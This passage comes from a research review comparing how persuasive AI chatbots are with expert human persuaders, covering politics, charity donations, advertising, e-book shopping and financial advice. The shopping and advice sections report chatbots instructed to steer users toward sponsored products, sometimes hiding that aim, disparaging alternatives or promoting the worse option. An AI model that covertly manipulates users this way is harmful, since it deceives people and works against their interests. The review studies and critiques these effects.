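| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours' paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | As above, plus about 8 hours' coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

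AI beat every group, and no individual human persuader in the first two experiments reached its average. AI's lead over elite debaters (4.6 points) was larger than elite debaters' lead over random members of the public (3.6 points).

The selected laypeople help test whether skill matters at all. The researchers picked them based on one set of conversations and measured them again on another, so that luck in the first set wouldn't be mistaken for skill. They still did about 50% better than random laypeople. Their better pay and four days' notice may explain some of the difference, but talent probably explains some of it too.

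Years of expertise may have added so little because training doesn't help much in a short conversation about politics, or because the format prevented the experts from using what they knew. There is some support for the second explanation. The canvassers had far more practice than the selected laypeople but did only about as well, and canvassing is normally done in person. In typed conversation, they couldn't use their voices or faces, and they lost most of the signs they might use to judge how a listener was reacting.

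The chat rules may also have held people back. To keep AI-written text out of the human messages, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A debater with eight hours of research notes had to retype every statistic, whereas people who sell by online chat can often paste in a prepared answer. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that this may have slowed the human side. The slowdown could matter a good deal, because an AI that had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters only tied with the coached debaters.

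The researchers partly answer the objection that their experiment lacked voice and video. They cite one study in which political messages on video had only a small advantage over text, and another in which attentive, nonjudgmental listening in video conversations did not make persuasion more effective. Those results make it less likely that the debaters would have overtaken the AI on a video call. They are weaker evidence about selling, where a good salesperson might see from a customer's face that the price is the problem.

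The conversations were also between strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. For example, someone who has bought three cars from the same dealer has a reason to believe her about the fourth that a typed argument can't provide.

The evidence against other objections is stronger. In the first two experiments, people dropped out at different rates depending on whom they were talking to, which could have distorted the comparison. But only about 5% dropped out in each experiment, and AI stayed ahead even under worst-case assumptions about the missing people. The researchers also checked whether AI led because the human persuaders tired over successive conversations or because participants had waited longer to reach a human, and found that neither explained the lead.

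AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was 8.7 points among people relatively opposed to a policy and 3.7 among those relatively favourable, perhaps because people who already agree have less room to become more favourable. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. If the same held for selling, AI would have its greatest advantage with reluctant or poorly informed customers, and a much smaller one with those who arrive ready to buy.

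### Coaching the debaters

People have improved at board games by studying AI systems that beat them, so Hackenburg and colleagues gave the debaters a chance to do the same. Forty-three of the 56 came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, see how far each one had shifted the listener's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

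This was the first time the debaters had received feedback on how persuasive they were. Their practice conversations before the first contest had only let them get used to the software. The lack of feedback is a real weakness of that contest as a test of human ability, since salespeople find out at the end of almost every conversation whether it worked.

With feedback, the debaters wrote longer messages and included more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the data are compatible with no improvement. The AI's lead over them in the same experiment narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. Only about half of that narrowing came from better debating, and the rest came from the AI doing slightly worse the second time. (The lead of 4.6 in the table is smaller than 6.0 because it compares the debaters with the AI's average over three experiments.)

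Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training people does not appear to close the gap. This holds for the training they tried, but that lasted only eight hours, which is very little. The AI's strategy came from earlier experiments that compared several approaches, so the AI had in effect already received the kind of coaching the debaters were getting for the first time. A fairer test of what people can learn would give them months of practice with a score after every conversation.

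### Asking for money

The fourth experiment came closer to selling because it asked people to give away money rather than change their minds about the monarchy. After a conversation with an AI, a canvasser or the neutral chatbot, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

The 18 canvassers came from the firm AppcoUK, whose team had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers paid them £140 an hour and offered the usual prizes. The canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

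In the November version of the paper, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus compared with the control chat, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6. The bonus was £1, so each point is a penny per person. Most news reports give smaller figures from the June draft. In issue 462 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, Clark puts the AI's lead at 10.8 points and quotes the draft's description of the AI as "nearly 3x more effective" than the canvassers.

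The AI's lead over the canvassers is more certain than the estimate that its effect was three times theirs. In the June draft, the interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 points, so the true multiple could easily be much larger or smaller than three. The interval for the AI's lead ran from 6.4 to 15.1 points, well above zero.

According to the same draft, the AI persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did, and its donors gave more on average. In sales terms, it had a higher conversion rate and a larger average order. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. This is some evidence against the view that people's warmth will always make up for their having less information, although warmth may be harder to convey by typing.

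However, participants in the experiment could give at most £1, which they had only just received, whereas the donors AppcoUK's team had signed up in earlier years gave about £36.50 each. At £140 an hour, a ten-minute conversation with a canvasser cost more than £23 and brought in less than seven pence of extra donations. The experiment didn't test whether the canvassers could persuade people to give larger sums of their own money, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the results may differ for large or recurring donations.

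Like most laboratory experiments, this one began with people who had already agreed to talk, so the canvassers never had to stop a stranger in the street. It covered only the stages of a sale where the seller answers objections and asks for the money. Experienced salespeople, who handle every stage, did not take part.

### Effects after several months

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back for a follow-up survey, typically ten months after the political conversations in the first two experiments and five months after those in the third. AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

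The participants from the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus, typically four and a half months after their conversation, and could again choose how much to give. The researchers detected no effect from the earlier conversation with either the AI or the canvassers. They had not filed a plan for the follow-up in advance, so this result deserves a little less confidence than the main results, but a decline this steep is unlikely to depend on the choice of analysis.

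One conversation usually doesn't change people for long, whether a human or an AI conducts it. How much that matters to a seller depends on the product. A shop selling a sofa needs the customer to stay convinced only until the return period ends, but a gym selling monthly memberships has a bigger problem if the customer's enthusiasm fades after a few months. An AI could talk to the customer again, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. The quiz experiment gives some reason to expect that this would work better for an honest AI than for a dishonest one.

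### Conversations compared with advertisements

In December 2025 *Nature* published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues. Short conversations with an AI moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign.

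Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, writes that such chatbots often outperform television advertisements. Lin and colleagues' evidence for this is indirect, because they did not show anyone an advertisement. They compared their results with the effects of advertisements in older experiments, which had different participants and settings.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a Yale University study, directly compared AI and human persuasion on one issue. Its two experiments included 19,145 people in total. In the first, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. Others had a typed conversation with one of four AI models that argued for the same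 policy, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

The advertisement raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the AI conversations raised it by 20.3. Of the four models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 raised support the most, by 22.4 points, and xAI's Grok 4 the least, by 18.8. These figures are changes in the share of supporters, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured average movement on a scale, so the larger numbers don't mean that the models in the Yale study were more persuasive.

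The study was meant to include a second comparison, on the minimum wage, but a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement. Chen and colleagues instead used a result from their 2025 study, in which an advertisement had shifted opinion by 9.7 points. After adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants, they estimated its effect at 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for AI. The adjustment reduced the advertisement's effect by well over a third, so this comparison depends heavily on the method used. Their second experiment tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, but did not include an advertisement. The claim that AI beats advertising in a direct test is therefore based on a single video about one policy.

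The AI also had more time with each participant than the advertisement did. In a typical conversation it wrote 614 words, several times as many as a speaker can fit into a one-minute video, and the participant typed 68 in reply. The advertisement achieved two-thirds of the AI's effect in a minute or less, so it may well have been more persuasive per minute of attention.

For a campaign or a company, the choice would depend on how many people are willing to talk to an AI and how many will watch an advertisement. On the Yale figures, to match the advertisement, an AI has to get at least two-thirds as many people into a conversation as would watch the advertisement to the end. When Chen and colleagues offered a dollar for a political chat in their 2025 study, fewer than one in a hundred of the people who saw the offer had a real conversation. Many people skip advertisements too, but watching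 one takes less effort because they don't have to type anything.

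## Experiments on why AI persuades better in text

In the Yale study, a typical AI conversation contained several times as many words as a one-minute video, and an AI has a similar advantage in word count over a person who types. AI may beat expert human persuaders because it says more, because it argues better, or both. The reason matters to a company that employs human sellers, because it can give them prepared text to paste into a chat much more easily than it can make them better at arguing.

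### Speed and length

To separate the two explanations, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a second experiment in which some participants talked to a restricted AI. It waited about a minute and a half before each reply and wrote roughly as many words as a debater. The models tended to miss exact word limits, so the researchers adjusted the instructions daily to bring the average length closer to the debaters'. They also counted fact-checkable claims.

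| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | about 5 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | |

(The debaters' claim counts follow from the finding that coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54%.)

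The restricted AI only tied with the coached debaters, so the AI's usual lead seems to come from the speed and length of its replies. The restricted AI kept people talking for almost as many turns as the unrestricted one, so shorter conversations don't explain why it lost its lead. Participants' ratings suggest that the information mattered most. The restriction lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points out of 100, but lowered ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by only six or seven.

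The restriction changed length and delay together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. A slow reply also gives people time to think of counterarguments. In the follow-up survey, though, AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders had. Its effect might have faded faster than theirs if it had worked mainly by leaving people no time to think.

The restricted AI tied with the coached debaters, but it wrote about 350 words over a whole conversation, while they wrote about 280 and made fewer than half as many claims. Per word, the debaters were at least as persuasive. AI won the main contest by supplying far more material in the same time, and there is little sign that its material was better.

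### What the claim counts show

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, a group's average number of claims predicted its persuasive effect with an R² of 0.89. This means that predictions from the fitted line had 89% less squared error than guessing the overall average for every group. The line uses a logarithmic scale for the number of claims, so going from 10 claims to 20 predicts the same gain as going from 20 to 40.

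Such a close fit doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The unrestricted AI made more claims than anyone else, but it also wrote more words and replied faster, which may have made it more persuasive. The researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims separately from these other factors. With only 13 points, a few extreme ones can also account for much of the fit.

Two checks make the number of claims a more plausible cause of persuasion. The number of claims predicted persuasion about equally well among the human groups alone and among the AI versions alone, so the relationship isn't only a general difference between people and AI. When the researchers put claims and words into one statistical model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. But the restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was only as persuasive. The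 debaters may have chosen better claims, or done something else that counting claims doesn't measure.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why more claims might persuade better, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If the second explanation is right, a salesperson could find the decisive argument by asking what the customer needs, without listing all the others.

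Liu and colleagues suggest that AI also persuades better because it expresses more conviction than people do. This doesn't explain the result with the debaters, where the AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, though also fewer hedges. Adjusting for these differences did not reduce the AI's lead.

### Taking the facts away

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested the role of facts more directly by removing them. In the first of its two experiments, GPT-4 tried to talk Americans out of a conspiracy theory they believed. When it argued with reasons and evidence, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When it had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points, even though GPT-4 told more stories and made more appeals to empathy.

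Another version roughly halved the length of the AI's replies and cut its claims by a third, from 26 per conversation to 18. Belief fell by 13.8 points, so if anything the shorter version did better. This is only weak evidence against the idea that volume matters, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, and the pattern in the debater experiments suggests that losing a third of the claims would reduce the effect by only about one point. The facts clearly matter, but it is much less certain that using more than about twenty helps.

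Facts also persuade people more when they don't know why they are hearing them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy with facts and evidence. It shifted attitudes by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice, and by 6.3 points among people who first read a card quoting its instructions, including one to hide its purpose. The chatbot had no information about who had seen the card, so the difference came from how people received its arguments.

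### Size, training and instructions

Volume explains part of AI's lead over people, but some AI models are also more persuasive than others. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, investigated why. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, and the models argued about 707 political issues in total. The researchers also used an AI fact-checker to rate 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

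| Change to the AI | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | +1.6 | higher in models with the same later training |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| The same, commercial models | +0.6 | |
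| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (compatible with zero) | +4.9 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Personal information about the listener | +0.4 | |

Computing power here refers to a model's size and the amount of text it learned from. More of it made models reliably but modestly more persuasive. A model with a hundred times the computing power of the leading ones would gain about 3.2 points. That is less than the difference between two versions of GPT-4o that were similar in size but differed in post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to produce text. The experiments found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among commercial models, which had all had different post-training.

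In the experiments in the third and fourth rows, the AI drafted many replies and sent the one most likely to change the listener's mind, as predicted by a second model trained for this purpose, called a reward model. Choosing the top draft helped the open models much more than the commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' drafts were too similar for the choice to matter. With this method, a small model that can run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a seller might not need the most advanced AI.

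Evidence on training methods is still inconsistent. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 835 people read texts instead of chatting. Training models to imitate persuasive arguments did help, but further training to prefer the better of two arguments added nothing.

Instructions increased persuasiveness about as much as the reward model did. The researchers compared several persuasion strategies with the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Focusing on facts and evidence worked best. Two methods from human campaigning did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Listeners may find these methods less convincing from a machine, so the result doesn't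 show that people should abandon them.

Most of the changes that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. An AI with the most effective combination of changes would shift attitudes by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version tested. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

False claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, and may not add to persuasion themselves. One model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make facts up, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the versions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, which is better evidence.

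### Personal information

The small effect of personal information seems to conflict with a well-known experiment. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. In some debates, the opponent was also given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of moving participants towards its side. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time.

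Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it, but they withdrew that statement in a September 2026 *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. In the corrected comparison, the odds were 49% higher with personal information. The confidence interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the result is compatible with either no benefit or a large one.

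The correction removes most of the disagreement. The *Science* experiments were far larger and put the benefit of using personal information between 0.2 and 0.6 points, on top of an effect of 8.5 points without it. Other results are mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), tailored appeals raised more money for charity in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones.

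The debates may still have made personal information more useful than it would be in longer messages. The researchers limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to pick one or two arguments, whereas an AI that writes 300 words can include many arguments and let the reader find the relevant one. The limit also allows another check on whether AI persuades better because it writes more. Human opponents wrote more than GPT-4 in these debates, and without personal information GPT-4 was not detectably more persuasive than they were.

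The experiments tested chatbots that tailored their words to details such as a person's age and politics. Shops usually want personal information that helps them recommend products, such as whether a customer has wide feet and needs shoes to match. The experiments provide little evidence about tailoring recommendations in this way.

### Listeners and false claims

In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, people's suspicions were almost useless as a guide to whether their partner's claims were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between their answers and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was 0.05, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned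 a lot.

In the quiz experiment, by contrast, people became more wary of Claude after it had argued against an answer they were sure of. This is probably because those quiz takers had a good idea of the right answer, whereas few people know the figures in a debate about the state pension age. Shoppers can also check some claims more easily than others. A laptop buyer will soon find out whether the battery lasts ten hours, but a life insurance buyer can't easily test a claim about how often the company pays out. A seller who wants repeat business therefore has more reason to be accurate about the battery than about the insurance.

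### From agreement to action

A sale requires the customer to act, and the methods that change people's minds may not be the best ones for getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, tree protection and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

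The methods that increased support for a petition most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Both correlations are uncertain. With only eight strategies, the second has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so the data can't rule out a fairly strong relationship.

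The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the worst of the eight strategies at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through small commitments raised it by 20.6. An AI that could choose among all the strategies did best, raising it by 23.7 points. Even the worst strategy worked well, which suggests that a seller would gain more from getting people into a conversation than from perfecting the script.

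The conversations changed attitudes most among people who did not already support a petition, but increased signing most among those who did. If shoppers behave like petition signers, AI's larger lead with reluctant people may be worth less to a seller than it seems. A customer who already wants a laptop may need help choosing a delivery date more than they need more facts about it.

AI also beat professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children, so its advantage extends beyond changing attitudes, though the reason may be different. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on seven ways of encouraging a donation, with the largest lead on helping them plan how to give. Information about the issue was not among its three largest leads. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. The donation experiment did not include a restricted AI, so it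 can't show whether the canvassers would have matched an AI that wrote as slowly as they did.

People's feelings about a chatbot don't reliably predict what they will do either. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which an AI's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations. A shop testing an AI seller should therefore count purchases and returns as well as ask customers whether they liked it.

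### Faster and more capable models

If AI persuades better mainly because it supplies more information, replying faster won't add much to its lead in text. It already replies in under a second, but an adult needs more than a minute to read a 294-word reply. AI's advantage should be smaller on the phone, because reading that reply aloud takes about two minutes and a human seller can talk just as fast.

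Adding more claims should bring diminishing returns. The gaps between the debaters, the restricted AI and the unrestricted AI imply a gain of roughly two points each time the number of claims doubles, so the AI would have to go from 37 claims in a conversation to about 74 to gain the next two points. Shoppers may also be less willing to continue a long conversation than the participants in these experiments, who were paid for their time. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) cites an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which longer conversations with more information took more mental effort and made people more inclined to stop using the AI.

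Newer models have not so far proved much more persuasive. GPT-5.6 shifted attitudes by 12.6 points in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o in the *Science* experiments. The comparison is rough because the newer study used shorter conversations, had no group without persuasion and included only issues on which AI had already been fairly persuasive. Choosing those issues should have favoured GPT-5.6.

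A large increase in persuasiveness would probably have to come from choosing better claims, since there is little room to add more. Better post-training could provide it, as the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o shows. The experiments also tested strategies that people had devised, so they provide little evidence about methods a superintelligent AI might discover.

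## Shopping experiments with hidden and labelled promotion

Like signing a petition or giving to charity, buying something takes more than a change of mind, but shopping experiments also involve choosing between products. They can test whether an AI that seems to be helping a customer can steer her towards a product that someone has paid to promote.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular American e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles with an average price of $7.40. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others described what they wanted to a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

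### Five ways to promote a book

The software randomly marked a fifth of the books that each person saw as sponsored, and promoted them in one of five ways:

| Condition | How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Listed them first on each page of results | 22.4% (18.3 to 26.5) |
| Chat placement | Showed them first in the chat, with the catalogue's own description | 26.8% (22.5 to 31.2) |
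| Active persuasion | Told the chatbot to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% (56.4 to 65.9) |
| Labelled persuasion | Did the same, but warned people and labelled the books "Sponsored" | 55.5% (50.6 to 60.4) |
| Concealed persuasion | Told the chatbot to persuade people and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% (35.9 to 45.5) |

The software picked the sponsored books at random, so they were on average as appealing as the rest. If promotion had no effect, people would have chosen one about 20% of the time. Search placement did not detectably raise that rate, but active persuasion raised it by 41 percentage points. Assuming that the chatbot deterred nobody from choosing a sponsored book, it redirected about half of the people who would otherwise have chosen a different one. The five models did not differ detectably.

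Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself. The 4.4-point gap between the two placement conditions could easily be chance, though the data are also compatible with a gap of up to about ten points. In the chat placement condition, the chatbot showed only five books at a time and described sponsored and unsponsored books in nearly identical language. Being listed first probably has little effect when a shopper can read all five descriptions in a minute. The chatbot changed people's choices when it argued for one of the five books.

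The chatbot promoted the sponsored books mostly by describing them more favourably than the others. Their descriptions were 67 words longer on average, and far more likely to use superlatives or to tie the book to the reader's stated tastes. The chatbot also often added caveats to the unsponsored books or gave them a flat line that offered no reason for interest. Conversations with more of this disparagement were the most likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues did not vary these tactics experimentally, so they can't show that disparagement caused the choices. If it did, disparagement suits a marketplace or a general assistant, which presents many companies' products, better than a shop that sells only its own.

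Unlike a bookseller who honestly prefers one novel to another, this chatbot was more enthusiastic about whichever books had been randomly marked as sponsored, and readers had no way to know that. It also made plausible claims about books' reception that went beyond the catalogue, much more often for sponsored books, though outright false claims were rare. The 61.2% therefore reflects both persuasion and manipulation, and an honest AI seller might do worse.

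### Redirecting a choice and creating a sale

After choosing, participants could keep their book or swap it for $1 in cash. The share who kept it ranged from 30% to 39% across conditions, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that the chat conditions would produce more sales than the search page, but found no good evidence of this.

Suppose 35 of every 100 shoppers keep their book in every condition, and they keep sponsored and unsponsored books equally often. The shop would then sell about 8 sponsored books and 27 others with search placement, and about 21 sponsored books and 14 others with active persuasion. Publishers who pay for promotion would sell almost three times as many books with active persuasion as with search placement, while the shop's total sales would stay the same.

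The experiment could have missed a modest increase in total sales. With about 400 people in each condition, the difference between two conditions is uncertain by six or seven percentage points either way. The test would probably not have detected a rise from 35% to 40%, even though an increase of that size would matter to most shops.

Salvi and colleagues read the similar keep rates as a sign that the chatbot had convinced people, because those who had merely gone along with it would have taken the money. But the rates could also be similar because the books were close substitutes. The chatbot chose all five to match the same request, and somebody who wants a Scandinavian crime novel may be nearly as happy with one as with another. People would then keep the sponsored book just as often without being convinced that it was better.

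The stakes were also very low. About two-thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book that typically cost over $7, and in a pilot almost everyone preferred $2. People have little reason to resist a suggestion about a product they value so little. They would probably think harder about a laptop or a pension, and Salvi and colleagues accept that their result may not carry over to expensive purchases. However, they chose which books to promote at random. A real advertiser could pay to promote a product only to people it suits, which should make persuasion easier.

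After the researchers told participants about the experiment and which books were sponsored, participants could reconsider. The share who kept their book then fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion conditions, or about one in seven of those who had kept a book. It fell by 3.2 points in chat placement and by 1.2 points in search placement, where the change was too small to distinguish from zero. A shop might see a similar rise in returns if customers found out how its chatbot worked, but part of the fall may be due to annoyance at having been in a study of manipulation.

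### Noticing the promotion

Salvi and colleagues also asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. The average score was 17.9% under active persuasion and 9.5% when the chatbot concealed its aim.

These figures combine people's ability to notice bias with their ability to identify what the chatbot was selling. Most people never became suspicious, but those who did could usually tell which books it was promoting. Under active persuasion, only 22.3% of people reported any bias, but they were right about 80% of the books they named. When the chatbot concealed its aim, 14.6% reported bias, and they were right about 68% of the books they named.

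Hiding the promotion made it less effective. To avoid attention, the chatbot described the unsponsored books more fairly and did less to link the sponsored ones to the reader's tastes. Shoppers then chose sponsored books 21 percentage points more often than the 20% expected by chance, down from 41 points. A company that hid its promotion would still do much better than by paying for first place on a search page.

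Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the label and warning, a reduction of about a seventh of the chatbot's effect. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. This comparison is also a little weaker than the others because participants were not randomly assigned to see labels. The labelled group took part in February 2026 and the unlabelled group in January.

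In the labelled condition the detection score was still only 35.1%, even though the labels were on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered the label without connecting it to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that openly declared promotion doesn't count as bias. A shopper can learn from a "Sponsored" label that someone has paid for a book's position, but not that the chatbot has played down the other four. The card that quoted a political chatbot's instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment came closer to revealing this kind of steering, and it halved the chatbot's effect.

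### A comparison with human advisers

The e-book experiment shows that AI can strongly influence people's choices, but it had no human salesperson, so it can't show that AI does this better than a person would. A bookshop assistant told to push one of five similar novels might also succeed more than half the time.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) used human participants, who divided a small income between savings and an index fund, then chose between two providers of the same fund. One provider took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. The other took 6 units and 3%. From a 100-unit payment, the first leaves (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 units and the second leaves (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2, before any change in the fund's value. The first provider is better for payments below about 67 units. The fund's performance affects both equally,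 so there is always a right answer, though it isn't obvious.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. Others first consulted a human or AI adviser by text chat, and the software randomly assigned the adviser a provider to promote. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose that provider. The AI adviser was GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, and it received no suggested arguments or tactics.

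| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Self-reported financial advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% |
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |

The chatbot was clearly more persuasive than ordinary people, whether its advice was good or bad. It is much less certain that it was more persuasive than financial advisers. The two chatbot versions combined did 6.4 points better than advisers when promoting the better provider and 3.6 points better when promoting the worse one, but only 200 investors met an adviser, so both results are compatible with no difference. Greubel and colleagues call this part of the experiment exploratory.

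The financial advisers also don't represent the best human sellers well. They qualified by listing the job on Prolific and didn't have to show any skill at it. Most investors sent only one message, which left an adviser little chance to ask questions or build trust. The chatbot could also have been stronger, since larger models were available. A test of a top salesperson against a frontier model could produce quite a different result.

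Knowing what they were doing did not protect investors much from bad advice. Among those who put at least 67 units into the fund, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, 70.5% did when an ordinary participant promoted the worse provider, and 48% did when a chatbot promoted it. But the fees and expected returns imply that the wrong choice cost an investor less than 10 pence on average, so many may have trusted the chatbot rather than do the arithmetic.

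The reason for the chatbot's lead is unclear. It wrote more than the human advisers, as AI did against the debaters, but adjusting for the length and style of the advice did not shrink the gap. A rating of each conversation's persuasiveness accounted for most of the gap in one analysis and about half of it in another. But GPT-5 mini produced those ratings, and it may give higher scores to arguments like its own.

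### When buyers can see the motive

When the chatbot belonged to the bank, investors knew that another participant was playing the bank and would receive a bonus that depended on the investors' choice. Greubel and colleagues expected this to make investors warier, but it made no detectable difference.

Other research suggests that a visible profit motive does matter. According to Tannenbaum's *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (2026), Farmer and Harding's *Artificial persuasion* (2026) reports that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people are willing to pay for products an AI recommends, relative to products a person recommends. This fits Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model.

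Across five experiments, Hwang, Lee and Yoon's *Something Smells Fishy* found that when a sales pitch was obvious, people considered messages from an AI assistant more credible than similar messages from a human assistant. People assumed that the AI was less likely to have hidden motives. This can be reconciled with the previous finding if buyers give an AI the benefit of the doubt until something reminds them that it works for a company. A human seller would lose less credibility when the motive is revealed, because buyers trusted him less to begin with.

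This doesn't explain why the bank's interest had no effect. One possible reason is that investors did not know which provider would earn the bank its bonus, so they could not tell which recommendation to discount. The experiments also measured different things. A shopper may be willing to pay less for everything an AI recommends and still choose its favourite from a list. In that case, the motive would reduce the prices the seller could charge more than its influence over what shoppers choose.

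### Advertising in deployed chatbots

OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, in February 2026. By the end of August they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that ChatGPT had ads in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers and over 1.2 billion weekly users.

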